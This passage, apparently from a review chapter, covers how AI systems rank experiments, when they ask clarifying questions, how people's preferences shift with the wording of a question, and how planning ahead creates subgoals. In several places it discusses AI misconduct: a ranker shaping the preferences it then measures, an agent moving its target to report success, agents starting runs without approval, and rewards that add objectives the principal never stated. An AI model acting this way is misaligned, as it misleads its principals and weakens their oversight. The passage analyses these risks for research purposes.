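The ranker can keep a set of utilities that fit everything the principal has said so far. If the same experiment comes first under all of them, the ranker doesn't need to ask anything else. If not, it can still choose the experiment with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most the principal could lose by not having picked the other one. Suppose L is between 10 and 60. Putting the toxicity test first could cost the firm at most 1.1 million, if L is 10, while putting the durability test first could cost it 1.4 million, if L is 60. If the firm accepts a possible loss of 1.1 million, it can run the toxicity test first without answering more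 questions.

If the ranker can attach probabilities to the utilities, it can average over them, as Lin and colleagues do when choosing experiments. It can also calculate what another question is worth. Suppose it thinks L has one of three values:

| L (millions) | Probability | Net value, durability | Net value, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 0.4 | −3.0 | 4.4 |

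On average the toxicity test is well ahead. Asking whether L is above 32 has a 0.2 chance of changing the order, which would gain 0.6 million, so the question is worth 0.12 million. Asking whether L is above 100 reveals more about L, 0.97 bits against 0.72, but is worth nothing because the toxicity test leads either way. Even if the answer is no, the test leads by 3.3 million to 2.5 million on average. A ranker that chose its questions by information gain would still ask whether L is above 100.

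Averaging makes sense when the probabilities describe doubt about what one principal wants, but it is harder to defend when they stand for several people who disagree. The two tests differ by 7.4 million at L = 200 and by 0.6 million at L = 20, so the person with the most extreme view would have the most influence on the order. A committee might prefer to see which test ranks first under each member's view.

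A long list of experiments needs fewer questions than it has pairs. Fifty experiments form 1,225 pairs, but a laboratory that can afford only three experiments just has to find the best three. The order of the other 47, and any disagreement about it, does not matter.

### Weighing a question against the user's effort

A question worth $120,000 clearly justifies taking five minutes of a manager's time. Whether to ask is less clear when a robot laboratory starts 1,000 experiments a day, or when the principal has already answered twenty questions. In 2026, several research groups had language models weigh the value of asking a question against the burden on the user when ordinary requests, such as booking a flight, left something out.

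In *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the model assign probabilities to what the user might want, then estimate how much the possible answers to each question would improve its final action. The model asks the best question only if the expected improvement is greater than a fixed cost per question, and otherwise acts. The expected improvement scales with the stakes. In their tests, a correct medical diagnosis earned 10 points and a correct guess in an animal game earned 1, so a question that raises the chance of being right by 2 percentage points is worth 0.2 points for the diagnosis and 0.02 for the game. At a cost of 0.05, the model should ask it only for the diagnosis.

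The researchers compared this rule with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model felt confident enough, after tuning both alternatives for each task and cost. Over four tasks, the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The results for one model, on the animal and medical tasks together, show where it went wrong:

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information rule |
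|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At the highest cost, the best policy was never to ask. A rule that asks only when the benefit exceeds the cost should not have asked either, so its negative score suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding that the models' stated probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for animals. The questions came from a prepared list, and all had the same cost, though real users might find some questions more burdensome than others.

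*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system in which the model writes its own questions. REVOIR keeps a small set of plain-language guesses about what the user means, and lets the user set the cost of reading and answering. In a simulated kitchen, it had to prepare meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions in this task, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain gave answers of similar quality to the original's but asked noticeably more clarifying questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they had more time to think,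 and seem to have used the time to refine an answer to the wrong question.

REVOIR also takes into account that the user can correct it afterwards, so it often acts without asking when corrections are easy. A ranker can likewise propose a list without asking first, because a principal who dislikes the list can send it back. But if an AI runs the durability test without asking, correcting it afterwards won't recover the 3 million that the test cost. An AI therefore has to ask more beforehand as it runs more of the laboratory by itself.

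These users were language models, and the researchers name tests with real people as an important next step. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed up to 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions, then rewarded a language model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 28 per cent of the details and the trained model 78 per cent. With no questions, both recovered about 14 per cent, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guessing. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it stopped too early.

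In the preregistered study that followed, 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, described it to the assistant, and answered as many questions as they liked before the assistant had an image made. With the trained model, people answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9 and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534, and the images were closer to the photographs. But the questions were longer and people wrote more in reply to each, so counting questions alone would overstate how much effort the model saved.

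### Whether there is a utility to find

The participants could look at the photograph at any time, so most questions had a right answer. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people who delegate a task may instead have uncertain or changing preferences. A firm has no equivalent of the photograph to check when it is asked how bad a toxic battery would be.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Each bet is worth just under $4 on average. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A person with a single underlying utility should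 put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the students put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness would have produced reversals in both directions, but students who had chosen the long shot rarely put the higher price on the safe bet.

The pattern persisted when 14 students played for real money after long and careful instructions. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that it also appeared among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. For one typical pair of bets there, 87 per cent of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. People probably set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it too little for the odds, whereas they attend more to the odds when they choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that anyone who infers a utility from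 bids or choices should be suspicious of the result. That applies to the earlier estimate of L, which came from what the firm once paid to avoid a recall.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes a later experiment that is closer to the battery problem. People saw a table comparing two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When they chose between the programmes, 67 per cent preferred the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

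The same might well be true of L. A manager asked what sum would be as bad as a toxic battery might say 20 million. The same manager, given a straight choice between losing 32 million and harming customers, might give up the money. The durability test ranks first under the first answer and the toxicity test under the second, and neither answer is obviously the manager's real opinion.

One reply is that people correct such inconsistencies when someone points them out. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the interviewer explained how someone could use their answers to take their money. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $8 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. The interviewer could sell the student the long shot for $8, swap it for the safe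 bet, and buy that back for $4. The student would have lost $4, and the interviewer could start again. The last two students refused to change their answers and insisted that they reflected how they felt.

So checks lead most people to give consistent answers, but the interviewers had become steadily more insistent, and people may not have held those answers before the interview. The manager could remove the contradiction by settling on either 20 million or 50 million, but the ranking depends on which figure the manager chooses.

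According to Slovic, several economists tried and failed to remove the reversals with larger payments and clearer instructions. Two later studies succeeded, in markets where people faced the same kind of choice repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. A laboratory that makes similar choices every week may come to resemble those markets, but a firm that decides once whether to launch a new material will not.

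A gentler approach is to help people think before they answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on consumer research in which people who had reflected on trade-offs stated more stable preferences. Stable preferences are useful because a ranker would otherwise have to redo the list every time it asked. If the answers also stay the same when the question is reworded, that is some evidence that they reflect more than its wording.

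Contradictory answers matter only if they fall on opposite sides of the value at which the ranking changes. If the manager's two answers imply 40 million and 90 million, the toxicity test ranks first either way. If they imply 20 million and 50 million, the answers don't settle the order, but choosing the wrong test would cost at most 0.9 million. The ranker can ask both ways, keep the whole range, and report a tie when the range includes the value at which the ranking changes. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suspected that for some choices nothing better is possible, because people have goals that they cannot convert into one another. If he is right, a ranker that always returns a complete order hides the fact that some choices have no settled order.

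### When the ranker chooses the questions

If questions partly create the preferences they measure, a ranker that chooses its own questions influences the utility it then uses to rank experiments. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that an AI aiming only to satisfy the preferences people express could do so by changing what they express. With L, the influence can be as small as deciding whether to ask for a number or offer a choice.

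An AI ranker doesn't need a motive to favour one type of question. Suppose its designers reward it for settling the order in as few questions as possible. In the road safety experiment, almost everyone gave the same answer to the fill-in question, but people split two to one on the direct choice. From such data, a ranker could learn to favour the fill-in question simply because it gives clearer answers. The ranker would then tend to underweight harm to people, although nobody had designed it to.

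The rules for choosing comparisons can have a similar effect. They favor options that already look good, because those are the ones an answer could move to the top. If the wording of an early question skewed the person's answer, the program may undervalue a whole class of results and seldom ask about it again. Adding a few random comparisons among the other options would make the process somewhat less efficient but might reveal the mistake.

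People can take back some of this influence without answering more questions. The firm could fix the wording in advance, or have someone other than the ranker's developer do it, and let the ranker choose only which values to ask about. It could also require the ranker to ask any question that decides the order in two forms. The ranker could explain how the answer affects the order, for instance that above 32 million the toxicity test goes first. This shows a manager why the question matters, but it also lets a manager who already wants the durability test answer "below" to put it first. The ranker can avoid most of that problem by asking before anyone sees the ranking and explaining afterwards.

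Slovic discusses a doctor in a similar position to the ranker. Under the usual model of informed consent, the doctor supplies information and the patient decides. The philosopher Douglas MacLean objected that if patients form their preferences during the conversation, the doctor helps form them, and should do so deliberately but without dominating the patient. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic drew a similar lesson for surveys that put a price on nature. They wanted the designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

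If a firm would accept either 20 million or 50 million depending on how the question is worded, and nothing else it has said or done favours either figure, the question has helped to create the answer. The firm can still decide for itself if the ranker shows it both figures, and the order of tests that follows from each, before it commits to one. If the ranker shows only the final figure, the firm has no way to know that it had a choice.

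## When the objective changes or no decision is in view

A firm that has settled on a figure for L may still revise its instructions when results come in, sometimes without any change in the values behind them. With L at 100 and durability unknown, building pays only if the chance of toxicity is below 5.7 per cent, so the firm might give the ranker that limit as a rule. If the material then passes the durability test, a safe battery is certain to earn 20 million, and building pays at any chance of toxicity below 16.7 per cent. A ranker given the payoffs can work out the new limit, but if it was given only the rule, somebody has to rewrite the rule.

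The firm may also change its mind. Suppose it set L at 20, started the durability test, and then learned that workers abroad would dismantle the old batteries by hand, so it raises L to 60. The durability result still holds, so the ranker needs the new L but no new data. If the material passed, the toxicity test is now worth 6.0 million instead of 2.0 million.

### Searching over problem formulations

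In real projects it is hard to tell which of these has happened. Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Experimentation*, describe a search for tungsten alloys that can work above 2,000 °C. The team had planned an ordinary optimization but changed the problem with every batch:

| Batch | What the team asked for |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minimum tungsten content, a single crystal structure, strength above 50 MPa at 2,000 °C, and a narrow solidification range to limit cracking |
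| 2 | A higher melting threshold, plus ductility |
| 3 | A further ductility requirement, with the strength requirement lowered to 40 MPa |
| 4 | A combined score for strength, ductility and solidification, replacing simple pass-or-fail filters |
| 5 | Rhenium allowed as an ingredient, and extra measures of how well the alloy prints |

A team that had always valued both strength and ductility would lower the strength requirement once it learned how hard the two are to combine. The extra printing measures may reflect a new concern.

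Khatamsaz and colleagues propose to automate such revisions by searching over formulations of the problem as well as over alloys. A formulation is a set of weights on properties such as strength and density, and solving it means finding the best alloy for those weights. A judge compares the resulting alloys, and a formulation scores well if its alloy wins many comparisons. A Gaussian process predicts the scores of untried formulations, and the program solves the most promising one next. The program also learns to predict which formulations have no solution and skips them. If the judge's preferences change, the program can switch to other weights and keep what it has learned about the alloys.

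The researchers tested the method in a simulation of turbine-blade alloys made from five metals. They wrote a fixed utility function, based on expert opinion and earlier projects, and used it instead of a person to judge the alloys. It gave ductility a weight of 1.5, strength 1.3, and density and solidification range 1 each. Each of the 30 runs began with 40 known alloys and lasted 40 steps. Most of the improvement came in the first few steps. The best alloy had a strength of 206.6 MPa, just above the 200 MPa at which more strength stops adding much utility.

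This shows that the program can find weights that serve a known, unchanging utility. It does not test how the method handles changes in the judge's objective, which was the main reason for proposing it. For real laboratories, Khatamsaz and colleagues plan a simpler method in which people compare alloys and the program searches the alloys directly. In both cases, the program infers the objective from the judge's choices, and the judge can reject the alloys if the inference is wrong.

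Language models can also propose objectives that nobody listed. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGA, in which some AI agents search for designs while others study the results and revise the objectives. Scientists seeking an antibiotic asked for molecules that kill the bacterium *E. coli*, do little harm to human cells and differ from known drugs, and they chose the measures for judging the results. A version that pursued only these original objectives found molecules with high predicted activity that looked little like usable drugs. In fully automatic mode, the agents identified this problem and added scores for metabolic stability and drug-likeness, and more of the molecules passed the scientists' measures. Du and colleagues made 28 of SAGA's molecules. Four of them blocked more than 80 per cent of the bacterium's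 growth when used with a helper compound that makes the bacterium easier to penetrate, and one of the four showed little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose.

Adding the scores is mostly inference, because they are guesses about what the scientists' goal requires, and a chemist or a laboratory test can prove them wrong. Choosing the balance between them is less clearly inference. How much potency to give up for stability depends on how doctors will use the drug, and an agent that picks a balance because nobody has considered the question is constructing part of the goal.

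### A change of goal in a working laboratory

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of objective during a real chemistry campaign. Óptima is a language-model agent that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimization, here on a robotic flow reactor. The operator asked for a high yield under greener conditions but gave no formula for "greener". Óptima wrote a score out of 100 that penalised the use of catalyst, reagents and light. This score closely matched those that operators had designed by hand for earlier, unrelated campaigns, which is some evidence that the agent had inferred what the operator meant.

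After 20 valid experiments, the best yield was 48.5 per cent, with a green score of 82.5. The operator then told Óptima to pursue yield alone. The agent carried all 20 results into a new campaign, and the next experiment reached 58.8 per cent, with a green score of 74.4. Two more experiments brought no further gain. No parallel campaign kept the old objective, so we can't tell how much the change contributed.

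An earlier campaign directed by people on the same equipment had reached a yield of 70.9 per cent, but it used 50 experiments, and 27 of them produced nothing, compared with two for the agent. The agent's campaign cost 13 per cent less, even with the language model fees. Someone who cares only about yield would prefer the result of the human-directed campaign, and someone short of starting material might prefer the agent's.

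The change of goal was easy because the laboratory had stored each yield separately and could calculate the green score from the reactor's settings. In another Óptima campaign, the program stored a penalty as if it were a measurement. The aim was a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at 65 degrees, and the program recorded every failed experiment as 180 degrees, a very bad result. After the first such entry, its next eight suggestions all contained less than 20 per cent ethanol, although the best result eventually came from the highest ethanol content the equipment could mix. Óptima later found the error and proposed restarting with the 18 valid measurements, and the operator approved.

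That campaign ended at 67.8 degrees. Möller and colleagues report that Óptima judged that 65 degrees was probably out of reach with those two ingredients and recommended trying others. It could have reported success by moving the target to 68, but that would not have helped someone who needed 65.

### Locking the score or rebuilding it

The main reason not to let an agent edit its own objective is that it may be tempted to move the target. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, advise researchers to approve the goals and the scoring program at the start, then lock both for the whole campaign. Where the score tracks the real aim only loosely, they recommend adding other measures as guardrails. In one of their campaigns, for example, an agent searching for a model to fit optical data passed over six models that had set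 a new best fit, five of them because they predicted new data worse.

A locked score can still stop being useful. In another campaign, the agent looked for sequences of pulses that protect the spins in a quantum sensor from interference. It scored about 10 million candidates in 16 hours of simulation. Under the conditions built into the score, the top sequence left 753 times less error than the best published one. When Reed and colleagues gave each spin a slightly different random field, as in a real sensor, the top sequence did worse than the published one at modest levels of disorder. A lower-scoring sequence beat the published one in every test and left 15 to 27 times less error in most. The agent had already warned that the top sequence beat this lower-scoring one in only two of 23 robustness checks. Locking the score had prevented cheating, but people still had to decide that the score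 no longer measured what they wanted.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, let their agents rebuild the score the agents were trying to improve. The agents took part in a contest to predict how unfamiliar human cells respond when biologists suppress particular genes. The official grader accepted only two entries a day, so over 34 days the agents judged 4,550 computer experiments with a local score meant to predict the official one. The first version of the local score had a correlation of 0.24 with the official score, and the best later version reached 0.88.

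One revision of the local score began when an entry gained 0.0115 on the official score but lost 0.010 on the local one. The agents found that the cells used for the local score had been measured in far more detail than the contest's cells, so they randomly discarded data from the local cells until the level of detail matched. They were inferring an objective, because they could detect errors in the local score by comparing it with an official grader that none of them could alter.

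The largest single gain came after the researcher pointed out that one of the six parts of the official score had been zero in every entry. That part gave credit only for errors below a certain size, and every entry's errors were larger. The agents had not treated the zero as a problem because nothing they tried had changed it. Once they added the underlying error to their objectives, the next record entry gained 0.0448, about a third of the month's total rise from 0.1041 to 0.2342.

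Only people released new versions of the harnesses, the software that determines how the agents search and interact with people. But the agents still had a good deal of discretion. They adjusted how individual runs worked, sometimes on their own initiative, for example by starting new runs without waiting for approval.

Wang and colleagues also counted how much steering the agents needed. They had to be told only once to follow rules that the system could check, such as never submitting an entry that nobody had requested, but the researcher had to repeat judgments about effort many times. The researcher asked the agents to use idle processors 14 times, including four times after they had built a tool to do this. The number of steering messages per 0.01 of improvement rose from about 11.5 early on to 19.1 at the end, partly because later gains were smaller.

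Even so, a few short messages a day were enough, and the agents set a new record after about 21 hours without a message. This was a single campaign on computers, with an official score that never changed. A day of work towards the wrong goal would do more harm in a laboratory that has scarce samples or runs experiments quickly. The flow reactor finished roughly one experiment an hour, so a daily review would put at most about 24 experiments at risk, compared with 1,000 in a laboratory that starts 1,000 a day.

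Revising the objective periodically is therefore probably enough when the old measurements remain useful after the goal changes and a day's experiments are cheap. Reviews can follow a fixed timetable, or an agent can request one when part of a score never changes or the leading candidate fails tests that the score does not include. People can then decide whether to change the objective.

### Choosing a question when no action depends on it

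Sometimes there is no objective to revise. A scientist who wants to know how immune cells control their genes may be unable to name any action that depends on the answer, so the ranker needs a substitute for the missing decision.

One substitute is information gain about a question that a person has picked. The AI computes the gain, but the ranking depends heavily on how the question is worded. Suppose a chemist asks which of four equally likely mechanisms, A to D, wears out the battery material. One test shows whether the cause is one of A and B or one of C and D, which yields 1 bit. Another shows whether the cause is A and, if so, which of 16 equally likely variants of A. For the chemist's question, the second test yields 0.81 bits and ranks below the first. If the chemist had asked for the variant too, the second test would have yielded 1.81 bits and ranked first. An AI that words the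 question can therefore influence the ranking as much as one that chooses L.

Information gain also depends on a list of possible answers and a prediction of the data each would produce. If the true reason the material wears out is not among the four listed, the ranker may use the whole budget on experiments that distinguish between wrong answers. An observation that is irrelevant to the question scores zero, even if it would have started a new field or led to a better instrument.

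Letting people regularly change the question reduces this problem. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves the choice of question to scientists, though it does not rank by information gain. After each round of analysis, an agent proposes hypotheses, and the scientist selects, edits or replaces one before other agents investigate it. The scientist can also ask a separate audit agent how the system reached its earlier results. With a biologist choosing among hypotheses about immune cells, the system identified genes that respond to many genes and influence many others, and found that they are linked to autoimmune disease.

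Queen and colleagues also report that an expert-steered run did better than an autonomous one. With expert steering, the system built a model that predicts the effects of protein mutations and outperformed all but one of 106 published baselines. This result is only weak evidence that people choose better questions in basic research, because prediction tasks have a clear score, while the hard part of basic research is often deciding what would count as success.

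### Scoring scientific importance

A ranker could also score each question for scientific importance, which King lists among the things an AI scientist should consider. The objective then depends on where the scores come from. If a panel of scientists rates the questions, the AI uses the panel's values. If a model predicts how often other researchers will cite the answer, it estimates a real quantity, but one the principal may not care about. If a language model produces its own ratings, the objective is constructed unless the ratings are meant to match someone's judgment and that person can correct them.

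A model's opinion should be used with care. Reed and colleagues found that their agents struggled to judge which questions were worth exploring and when to give up on an idea. Queen and colleagues cite earlier findings that ideas from language models look more novel than they turn out to be, and that many resemble one another. A ranker that used a language model for all its importance scores might lead many laboratories to pursue the same few questions.

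Ratings from people raise a different problem, because importance has to be combined with the chance of getting an answer. Suppose a panel rates one question 9 out of 10 and another 3. One experiment has a 5 per cent chance of settling the first question, and another, at the same price, has a 50 per cent chance of settling the second. Multiplying ratings by probabilities puts the second experiment ahead, by 1.5 to 0.45. But the panel may not have meant that the first question is three times as important as the second. If it thinks the first is more than ten times as important, the first experiment should rank higher.

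Even a careful panel can rate only the questions it has thought of, and it may not foresee what an answer will lead to. People can revise the ratings as a field develops, but a low rating may keep anyone from running the experiment that would have shown the rating was wrong.

### A rule modelled on experts' judgment

An earlier approach did without questions altogether. Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Emulating Expert Insight*, wanted a way to choose measurements when scientists are exploring a material and have no target to optimize. They reasoned that an expert would measure most densely where results change quickly, and turned this into a formula for the value of a measurement:

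$$U(x_i,y_i)=\sum_j g(y_i,y_j)\exp\left(-\frac{h(x_i,x_j)^2}{2\,h_{\min}(x_i)^2}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the conditions of measurement $i$ and $y_i$ for its result. The function $g$ measures how much two results differ, $h$ measures how far apart their conditions are, and $h_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest other measurement. A measurement scores highly if its result differs from those of its neighbours.

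Suppose a scientist has measured a material at 100, 110 and 120 °C. The results at 100 and 110 are identical, and the result at 120 differs from both by 1 unit. The three measurements have values of 0.14, 0.61 and 0.74. A Gaussian process estimates this value at other temperatures, and the program concentrates its next measurements around the change.

In a simulated X-ray study of a sample containing four phases, or structural forms, this method mapped the sample with about a tenth of the squared error of an evenly spaced grid. On real data from barium titanate, which changes structure several times as it warms, the basic formula did no better than the grid because the changes are so faint. Carbone and colleagues had to build in knowledge of what kind of change to look for, so they trained neural networks to recognise the material's four structures and used them to measure how much two results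 differed. The program then focused on the transitions, but the grid still recovered the overall composition about as well, if not better.

The rule can also direct measurements toward a sharp change caused by an equipment fault. It scores a flat result low even when theory predicts a change, yet in 1887 Michelson and Morley made one of the most important findings in physics by detecting almost no difference in the speed of light between directions.

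The developers based this objective on what they believed experts do, rather than estimating it from any particular scientist's choices. As with information gain, a scientist can choose the formula as the ranker's goal, but a laboratory that leaves it as the default has let the developers' goal replace its own. Carbone and colleagues also used the formula in a way that avoids this. They used it to colour a map of results from 375 nanoparticle experiments, and a scientist used the map to decide which regions to examine.

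Periodic human revision works less reliably in basic research than when a known goal changes. People can change the question after every round, but they need to know which results the ranker ignored because of the current question. A list of the highest-scoring results won't show them, because an unexpected result may have scored zero. An AI can search separately for surprising results and check whether faulty equipment caused them, but it has no stated objective for choosing which of the rest to fund. A laboratory could set aside part of its budget for these and let a scientist choose among them. How much to set aside depends on how confident its scientists are that they are asking the right question.

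## Planning several experiments ahead and the subgoals it creates

As with the two catalysts, scoring experiments one at a time can put them in the wrong order even when every payoff, price and probability is correct. For example, at L = 200 the battery firm's durability test is worth nothing by itself, but if the firm can run both tests at the same prices as before, it should still run the durability test first.

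| Plan at L = 200 | Expected spending (millions) | Expected payoff after costs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Durability only | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Toxicity only | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Toxicity, then durability if safe | 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Durability, then toxicity if durable | 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 | 5.5 |

Both two-test plans are worth 9.0 million before costs, so they differ only in what the firm spends. A bad result in the first test makes the second unnecessary, which happens half the time if the firm tests durability first but only one time in ten if it tests toxicity first.

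At these prices, the firm should run the durability test first whatever L is, though it would then skip the toxicity test if L is below 10. When the firm could run only one test, it had to say whether L was above 32. It no longer has to when it plans two tests ahead, so a longer lookahead can reduce what people have to supply.

According to *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (2026), scoring each experiment on its own ignores that the best second experiment depends on the result of the first, and that the first should be chosen partly for how its result will shape the second. The standard solution is to work backwards from the last experiment, as Raiffa and Schlaifer did. A ranker can also learn a complete policy in advance. *MD-BED* (2026) contrasts this approach with choosing each experiment for its immediate value.

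Short lookahead can also end a programme too early. If the toxicity test cost 6 million, each test alone would lose money, so a ranker scoring them separately would recommend neither. Testing durability first, then toxicity only if the durability test is passed, would earn 3.0 million. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) proves that the best rule stops only when the reward for stopping is at least the expected value of continuing.

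In many problems, choosing experiments one at a time loses little compared with planning ahead. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) finds that, in some regression problems, choosing one data point at a time does nearly as well as planning the whole set. When each extra observation adds less than the one before, a classic result guarantees that always taking the best next observation achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible gain. But these results are for cases where every useful measurement is available from the start.

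### Experiments that only build a capability

Building a microscope lets a biologist make new measurements of cells, although the building itself reveals nothing about them. Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, call such steps constructive experiments. In their model, each experiment has a price, a list of capabilities it requires and a list of capabilities it grants. A capability can be an instrument, a calibrated test, a simulator or access to a dataset.

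Suppose a laboratory wants to answer a yes-or-no question with 95 per cent confidence, starting from even odds. A weak probe costs 1 and is right 55 per cent of the time. Three builds, which cost 5 each and must be done in a fixed order, unlock an exact probe that also costs 1. Completing the builds and using the exact probe costs 16 in total. If the laboratory uses only the weak probe, it has to repeat it until one answer leads the other by 15 results, which takes about 136 probes on average.

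A ranker with a lookahead of two never starts building. The exact probe is four steps away, beyond its lookahead, so the first build appears to cost 5 and yield no information, while the weak probe offers a little. The ranker chooses the weak probe, then faces the same comparison and chooses it again. If somebody else completed the first two builds, the exact probe would be two steps away and the ranker would go on to reach it.

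Hassoon and Dredze prove this for a whole class of rankers. A ranker belongs to the class for lookahead $d$ if its scores have three properties:

- The score depends only on an experiment's cost and on the results that could follow within $d$ steps.
- At equal cost, a garbled version of some results never scores higher than the originals, which is the ordering in Blackwell's theorem.
- Any action that leads to some information about the question within $d$ steps scores higher than any action that leads to none.

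Their indistinguishability lemma shows that when more than $d$ builds remain, a ranker in this class must give the next build the same score as an action that costs the same and does nothing. By the third property, the weak probe then ranks above the build, however little the build costs.

The resulting loss has no upper limit. Write the weak probe's accuracy as $(1+\gamma)/2$, so that $\gamma$ is 0.1 in the example, and let $\varepsilon$ be the accepted chance of error and $c_b$ the price of a build. For a chain of $d+1$ builds, the ratio of the ranker's expected cost to the lowest possible cost grows at least in proportion to

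$$\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\gamma^2\,\big((d+1)c_b+1\big)}$$

As $\gamma$ shrinks, the ratio grows without limit. If the weak probe were right only 51 per cent of the time, the ranker would need about 3,300 probes, while the building route would still cost 16. A longer lookahead helps with any particular chain, and a lookahead of four is enough here, but for every fixed lookahead there is some chain that is too long by one build.

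The theorem concerns rankers that aim for a fixed level of confidence. A ranker that subtracts cost from the value of information is more likely to stop early. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing, so a guess is worth 50. With a lookahead of two, this ranker runs about four weak probes, until one answer leads by two results, and then stops because two more probes could not put the other answer ahead. It is right 60 per cent of the time, and its expected payoff after costs is about 56, compared with 84 for the building route.

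Trying actions at random can eventually find the right builds, but it does not solve the problem in general, because a real laboratory could buy hundreds of things that have no bearing on the question, and choosing at random would mean buying those too.

### Pricing the route to an answer

Hassoon and Dredze propose a planner, CG-Plan, that estimates the cost still to be paid before the question is answered:

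$$h=h_{\text{cap}}+h_{\text{exp}}$$

The first term is the lowest total cost of the missing builds that the question requires. The second is a rough minimum cost for the experiments that follow, equal to the evidence still needed divided by the fastest rate at which any experiment could supply it. CG-Plan compares this estimate with the cost of answering the question directly, takes the first step of the lower-cost route, and recalculates after each result. In the example, it would compare about 16 with about 136 and start building, without listing every possible sequence of experiments.

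The researchers tested CG-Plan on simulated logic circuits. Observing the outer parts of a circuit had a low cost but revealed little about the inner part in question. Measuring that part required building two tools in order. CG-Plan answered correctly in all 100 circuits, at an average cost of 9.2 from a budget of 30. A ranker that maximised information gain per unit of cost built no tools and failed in all 100. Rankers with longer lookahead succeeded exactly when their lookahead extended past the last build to the measurement it made possible.

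When the outer parts of the circuit revealed more, ranking by information gain succeeded every time and cost less than CG-Plan, which sometimes built tools it did not need. So CG-Plan's advantage depends on direct measurement being expensive. A general search method that simulates random sequences of future actions also solved the circuits, but it needed at least 300 simulations per decision, and 3,000 when the chain had five builds.

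Both methods received a complete and correct list of what each build would unlock. Scientists often lack such a list because nobody knows which instrument will make a quantity measurable. Hassoon and Dredze designed the problems so that short lookahead would fail, and they state that the results do not show that long chains of builds are common in real science. They suggest checking past discoveries for cases where scientists had to build something that a short-sighted ranker would have rejected. The theorem also may not cover a language model that scores experiments directly, since the model could have learned from the scientific literature that microscopes are worth having.

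At least one physical experiment has involved a short chain of this kind. In *Goal-Driven Autonomous Optical Experimentation via a Self-Recursive Hardware–Software Harness*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents match colours seen through augmented-reality glasses against a changing background. The glasses could display only a catalogue of preset colours, so the agents wrote a new control program that could hold any colour steady while a spectrometer measured it. The program took no measurements itself, but it let the agents test colours that their model suggested, while the aim of matching the colours stayed the same. For one target, two rounds of adjustment cut the colour error from 19.8 to 1.2 on a standard scale. This shows that agents can build what an experiment needs. Zhu and colleagues leave the choice between measuring again and building a new capability to future work, so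 the study does not show whether agents can rank the build correctly.

### What the longer plan adds

A build in such a plan is a subgoal, an intermediate state sought only because it helps reach a further goal. In the example, that goal is an answer the laboratory asked for. If another laboratory publishes the answer after the first of the three builds, the other two lose their value and a correctly designed ranker drops them. A ranker that kept buying equipment after that would have some other objective.

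Hassoon and Dredze tested CG-Plan with as many as eight decoy builds, which granted capabilities irrelevant to the question, and it still completed only the two builds it needed. Rewarding a ranker for keeping many future options open would also encourage it to build, but a decoy could then earn as much reward as a necessary tool. Designers who used this reward to compensate for short lookahead would be adding an objective that the principal never stated.

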